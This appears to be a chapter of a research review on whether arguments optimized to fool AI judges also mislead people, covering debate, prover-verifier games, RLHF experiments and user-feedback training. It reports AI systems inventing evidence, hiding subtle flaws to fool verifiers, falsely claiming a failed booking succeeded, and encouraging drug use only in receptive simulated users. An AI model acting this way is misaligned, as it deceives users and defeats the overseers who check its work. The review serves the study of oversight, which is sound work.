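An experiment on a model judge alone measures only $S + M$, so it can't show how much of a weakness people share. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives another reason to test people. Irving and Askell think debate may amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debaters learn to expose errors when the judge is strong, but they learn to use fallacies when the judge finds them convincing. Debate may help judges above some threshold of ability and make matters worse below it. Irving and Askell present this as an intuition and say that only experiments can show which side of the threshold people are on.

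Because models in 2019 could not debate well, "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed using human experts as debaters and laypeople as judges. The question should have a known answer and a plausible false one, and the debaters should know more than the judge. The debaters should also be skilled, because honest debaters who beat unpractised liars might still lose to liars who had learned what works.

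In one informal trial, a layperson judge believed the lying debater because they misunderstood the question, which was about theoretical computer science. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In the next trial, a judge could ask questions throughout. A model judge might not have misunderstood the question, so testing one would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

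Tests of people can also make them look like better overseers than they are. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered factual questions with a language model's help and did better than either people or the model alone. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, though harder questions may also take longer. That strategy works well while the model is usually right, but people using it would not catch a persuasive falsehood. To find out whether people can catch one, researchers need to report people's accuracy separately for the cases where the model is wrong.

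## Experiments that optimize arguments against a judge

In a direct test of transfer, a system would optimize arguments for false claims to persuade a model judge, and people would then see those arguments mixed with ordinary arguments for the same claims. Several experiments come close to this design, but most leave out either the people or the ordinary arguments.

### How to train a persuader

Developers usually build a reward model from pairs of answers. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

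$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If they are equal, the reward model predicts an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points raises that to 95%. The formula doesn't depend on whether either answer is true, so if people tend to choose answers with made-up statistics, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly.

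A developer can use these scores for best-of-n selection, which leaves the persuading model unchanged, or for reinforcement learning, which repeatedly updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of updates, the model may write things that the original would almost never have written and that best-of-n selection would therefore be very unlikely to find. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from the original. The whole process, from people's choices to the finished model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

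Preference optimization, a related method, needs no separate reward model. It trains the persuader on pairs of texts, making it more likely to produce the preferred text and less likely to produce the rejected one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves of it, and what score it gets in training. Training raises the score, and searches often find edits that raise a model's score without improving the answer. The effect transfers to people when their approval of wrong answers rises along with the score.

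### Provers and verifiers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, came closest to testing transfer with a model judge that kept improving. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, would accept. They mainly wanted to make correct solutions easier for people to check, but the method also produced wrong solutions optimized to fool the verifier. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

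Each round of training has two phases. First, the verifier trains on a balanced mixture of correct and wrong solutions by earlier provers, learning to predict whether a solution is correct. Then the prover, in one of two roles, learns to convince that verifier. In the helpful role, it should solve the problem correctly. In the sneaky role, it is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and to keep the explanation otherwise as coherent as possible.

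The reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores below average gets a fixed penalty, whether or not it is correct. If a solution scores above average, the margin is its reward if it suits the role and its penalty if it doesn't. A sneaky prover therefore does best by writing a wrong solution that scores unusually high.

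Both models return to their original state before the next round, but the verifier's new training examples include the latest sneaky solutions. A trick that worked in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training before its wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

The verifier's robustness depended on its size relative to the prover. When the researchers trained separate provers purely to attack it, a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round. One with a hundredth withstood all three after the initial round, for as long as the researchers ran them. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too small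 to train stably. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings for the extreme sizes.

### From nonsense to a single flaw

Some of the early wrong solutions would not fool a person. The verifier gave a high score to one that was supposed to work out how much lemonade a seller had left but included the claim that "women who sell lemonade often have lots of family members".

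Later solutions look much more like ordinary mathematics. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the project, gives two sneaky answers to the same problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In the first round, the prover got Shawna's age right but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the third-round answer is correct, so a reader who checks only the multiplication will miss the mistake.

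To measure this change, the researchers had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The worst portion of each solution still got a very low rating, but the average rating rose over the rounds. The solutions were becoming more like the proof that 2 = 1, with one false step among many sound ones.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover that had no assigned role and received the verifier's score as its only reward. Against the weaker verifiers, this prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%. Nobody had told it to write wrong solutions, but the verifiers' mistakes were enough to reward it for doing so.

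### Did people also miss the flaws?

Although people still caught a comparatively high share of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, their accuracy fell over the rounds. The paper's abstract presents this decline as evidence that the training affects people as well as the verifier. But the result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, for reasons they explain in their appendix.

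In the pilot, ten people had one minute to judge each solution. They judged solutions from the earliest round first and worked through later rounds over about a month. If they became tired or careless during that time, their accuracy would have fallen even if the later solutions were no harder to judge. Practice could instead have improved their accuracy and hidden part of a real decline.

Other results from the pilot are weak evidence against fatigue. The same people judged solutions by the prover trained only on the verifier's score, also in order, and their accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. But with only ten people, the pilot could easily have missed a change.

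The main human study avoided these problems but included no sneaky solutions. The researchers randomly assigned solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one without a calculator or scratch paper and worked for no more than four hours. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, including its honest mistakes. When the researchers instead trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimized solutions, according to OpenAI. The evidence that writing for a small verifier can help people judge solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that fooling the verifier also fools people.

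Even without its flaws, the pilot would have been an incomplete test of transfer, because it had no sneaky solutions written by the same prover before training, under the same instruction to hide a subtle flaw. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the solutions' effect on people came from the instruction and how much from the verifier's rewards. The change over the rounds is still interesting because it fits the score model's prediction that when a judge loses some of the weaknesses that people don't share, a search should find more of the shared ones.

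Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the method's loss of accuracy. They trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time and the originals 57.0%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. The sneaky model again needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, so their results don't show whether people find the rewritten ones easier to judge or the sneaky ones more misleading.

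### Selecting arguments for debate and consultancy

Kirchner's participants saw one solution at a time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimized arguments have a different effect when an opponent can answer them. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the advocates could read but the judges could not. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model that hadn't seen the story picked the one it rated most persuasive.

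Debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds, and consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the story, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations. After training and screening, 21 people judged the final set of 47 questions.

| Judge | Accuracy without an advocate | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
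|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People accepted the consultant's answer 56 percentage points more often when the consultant was honest than when it was dishonest, while the gap for the model judge was only 8 points. Because half the consultants were honest, each gap equals twice the judge's percentage accuracy after consultancy, minus 100.

People's confidence in their verdicts after debate also helped predict whether the verdicts were right. In one version, people gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. An overseer could therefore accept the confident verdicts and check the others more closely.

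### Why selection helped the truth in only one format

Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they optimized the advocates. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

In a debate, persuasion is relative. To measure it, the researchers used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win a game. They gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer, $E_C$, and another for arguing the wrong one, $E_I$. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the chance that the judge chooses correctly is

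$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_C - E_I)/400}}$$

When the correct side's rating is 100 points higher, the judge is right 64% of the time, and when it is 200 points higher, 76% of the time. If optimization raised both sides' ratings equally, the judge's accuracy wouldn't change. In a tournament of 20 debaters, the more persuasive debaters had a larger lead when they argued for the correct answer, so optimization must have helped the correct side more.

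The quotations probably explain much of this. A story usually contains better support for the correct answer, and the judge could trust any quotation the software had verified. More persuasive debaters used more verified quotations. The judge's accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotations and left only the debaters' arguments, and it was highest with quotations alone. This suggests that the arguments mainly helped the debater defending the wrong answer.

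A consultant has no opponent, so becoming more persuasive can help it win whether its answer is right or wrong. The models already defended correct answers well, but some conceded when assigned wrong ones. The researchers suggest that dishonest consultants therefore had more room to improve. If consultants always won, the judge would be right 50% of the time, because half the consultants argue for the wrong answer.

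The human results can't confirm this pattern because people saw only arguments selected from 16 candidates. They did better after debate than after consultancy, but no comparison group judged unselected arguments, so we can't tell whether selection affected their accuracy. The evidence that stronger optimization helps in debate comes from model judges. The pattern also held for judges other than the model that selected the arguments, so a quirk of that model is a less likely explanation.

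The benefit may also depend on having a text to quote. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story that fits its answer. Even with verified quotations, people made mistakes, and the most common ones could happen without a fallacy if the right evidence was missing. In debates, people were most often wrong because the correct side had argued poorly, usually with badly chosen quotations. In consultancy, they most often failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the passages that contradicted it.

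### When training made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues compared people's judgments of optimized and unoptimized arguments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers. One version learned from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, many of them from Khan's experiment. Another learned from a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models.

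A second experiment used a model that writes programs. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed two simple tests. A pilot study had found that people usually judged programs by writing a few simple tests. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

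The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers:

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training | Increase |
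|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialized reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The main increases, which the paper gives as 24.1% and 18.3%, are in percentage points. In relative terms, people approved wrong answers about 50% to 60% more often. Training barely improved the models' accuracy.

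These figures include only questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training. Each passage question had two possible answers, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times, and only its argument could have changed. Apart from the choice of starting model, this is almost exactly the right comparison for testing transfer.

People don't seem to have been less careful with the trained models' answers. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators who judged the specialized version, 76% of those who judged the general one and 90% of the programmers, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people.

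Before training, the passage model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it invented more plausible evidence, quoted selectively and argued more consistently. On a question about open-access journals, which are free to read, the trained model defended its wrong answer with invented figures about economic benefits, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The model's errors about cause and effect also became subtler after training. People had often recognized the cruder ones in its earlier arguments.

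Training made the incorrect programs more tangled, with fewer separate functions. Evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the error easier to find.

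The flawed rewards seem to have mattered, because models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong. But part of the increase may come from better basic writing. Before training, the passage model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Fixing this would make almost any argument more convincing, whatever judge had rewarded it. A fluent model that had never trained against a judge would have been a stricter comparison.

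### A dispute about the training setup

Researchers who later inspected the released code for this experiment argue that the training setup encouraged the model to bluff. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not check which answer was correct but could still reward an argument for sounding plausible.

The model in training usually couldn't find the answer either, because it saw only the beginning of the story. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked the information needed to answer the question. Reading more carefully can therefore seldom increase the model's reward, although arguing more persuasively can.

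The critics then reran the passage experiment with the general reward model, but without human evaluators. With the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together, and by the end about 70% of the model's answers were correct.

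But the missing text was only one cause of the original pattern. When the critics shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and instructions, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose. Changing the model and instructions was therefore enough to stop the decline, while providing the full stories allowed the model to learn the correct answers.

The critics reran neither the programming experiment nor the version with the specialized reward model. They did find that roughly a third of the programming problems had been cut short and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense code.

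The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to represent people who don't have time to check a long text, and that many training systems shorten their inputs. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They still consider the deception unintended, but they accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

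The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it does less to weaken the evidence that arguments that fool AI judges also fool people. People approved more of the wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they could consult the passage and the reward model could not. This is good evidence that arguments optimized against a judge with no access to the facts can mislead people who have some access but little time. It doesn't show whether arguments optimized against a better-informed judge would also mislead people.

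The model gave fewer wrong answers in the corrected simulation, but this also doesn't show whether people would find the remaining ones less convincing. A model could become right more often and also more persuasive when it is wrong. To find out, the critics would have had to repeat the human study and report people's approval of wrong answers separately.

### Training on people's reactions

A persuader can also learn from its audience's reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error. Users tended to give a bad rating when the assistant reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

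The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it did learn to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. As with Kirchner's provers, blocking an obvious trick led to a subtler one. Other filters sometimes reduced harmful behavior, but none worked best in every scenario.

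The models also learned to treat users differently. In a therapy scenario, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use. The model learned to identify these users from background information and encouraged the behavior only in them, giving the others appropriate advice. A test that averaged over all users could easily miss this. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid raters judging it, so it can learn only what works on paid raters in general.

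No real users took part, so the experiment can't show whether these tactics would work on people. Some probably would. A real customer, for example, couldn't see the failed booking attempt and would have no immediate reason to doubt the assistant. But the simulated users rewarded encouragement of drug use only when the researchers had set them up to do so, and it is unknown how many real people would react the same way.

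Training on real people's reactions doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts about ten political and social issues, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state. Three sets of texts came from successive versions of a small Llama model. The researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing to write persuasive texts. They then trained it on examples of persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization on pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's opinions more than the other.

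| Source of the text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| Same model after training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Same model after preference optimization | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Each of those groups had about 175 people, so the added benefit could still be nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the persuasive arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. It is surprising that GPT-4 did not beat a neutral text, given how well similar models persuaded people in other experiments.

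Dalmiere and colleagues therefore don't contradict the earlier result from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose reward model did help small models persuade people. Both experiments used changes in people's opinions as the training signal, so neither tests whether arguments optimized against a model judge also persuade people.
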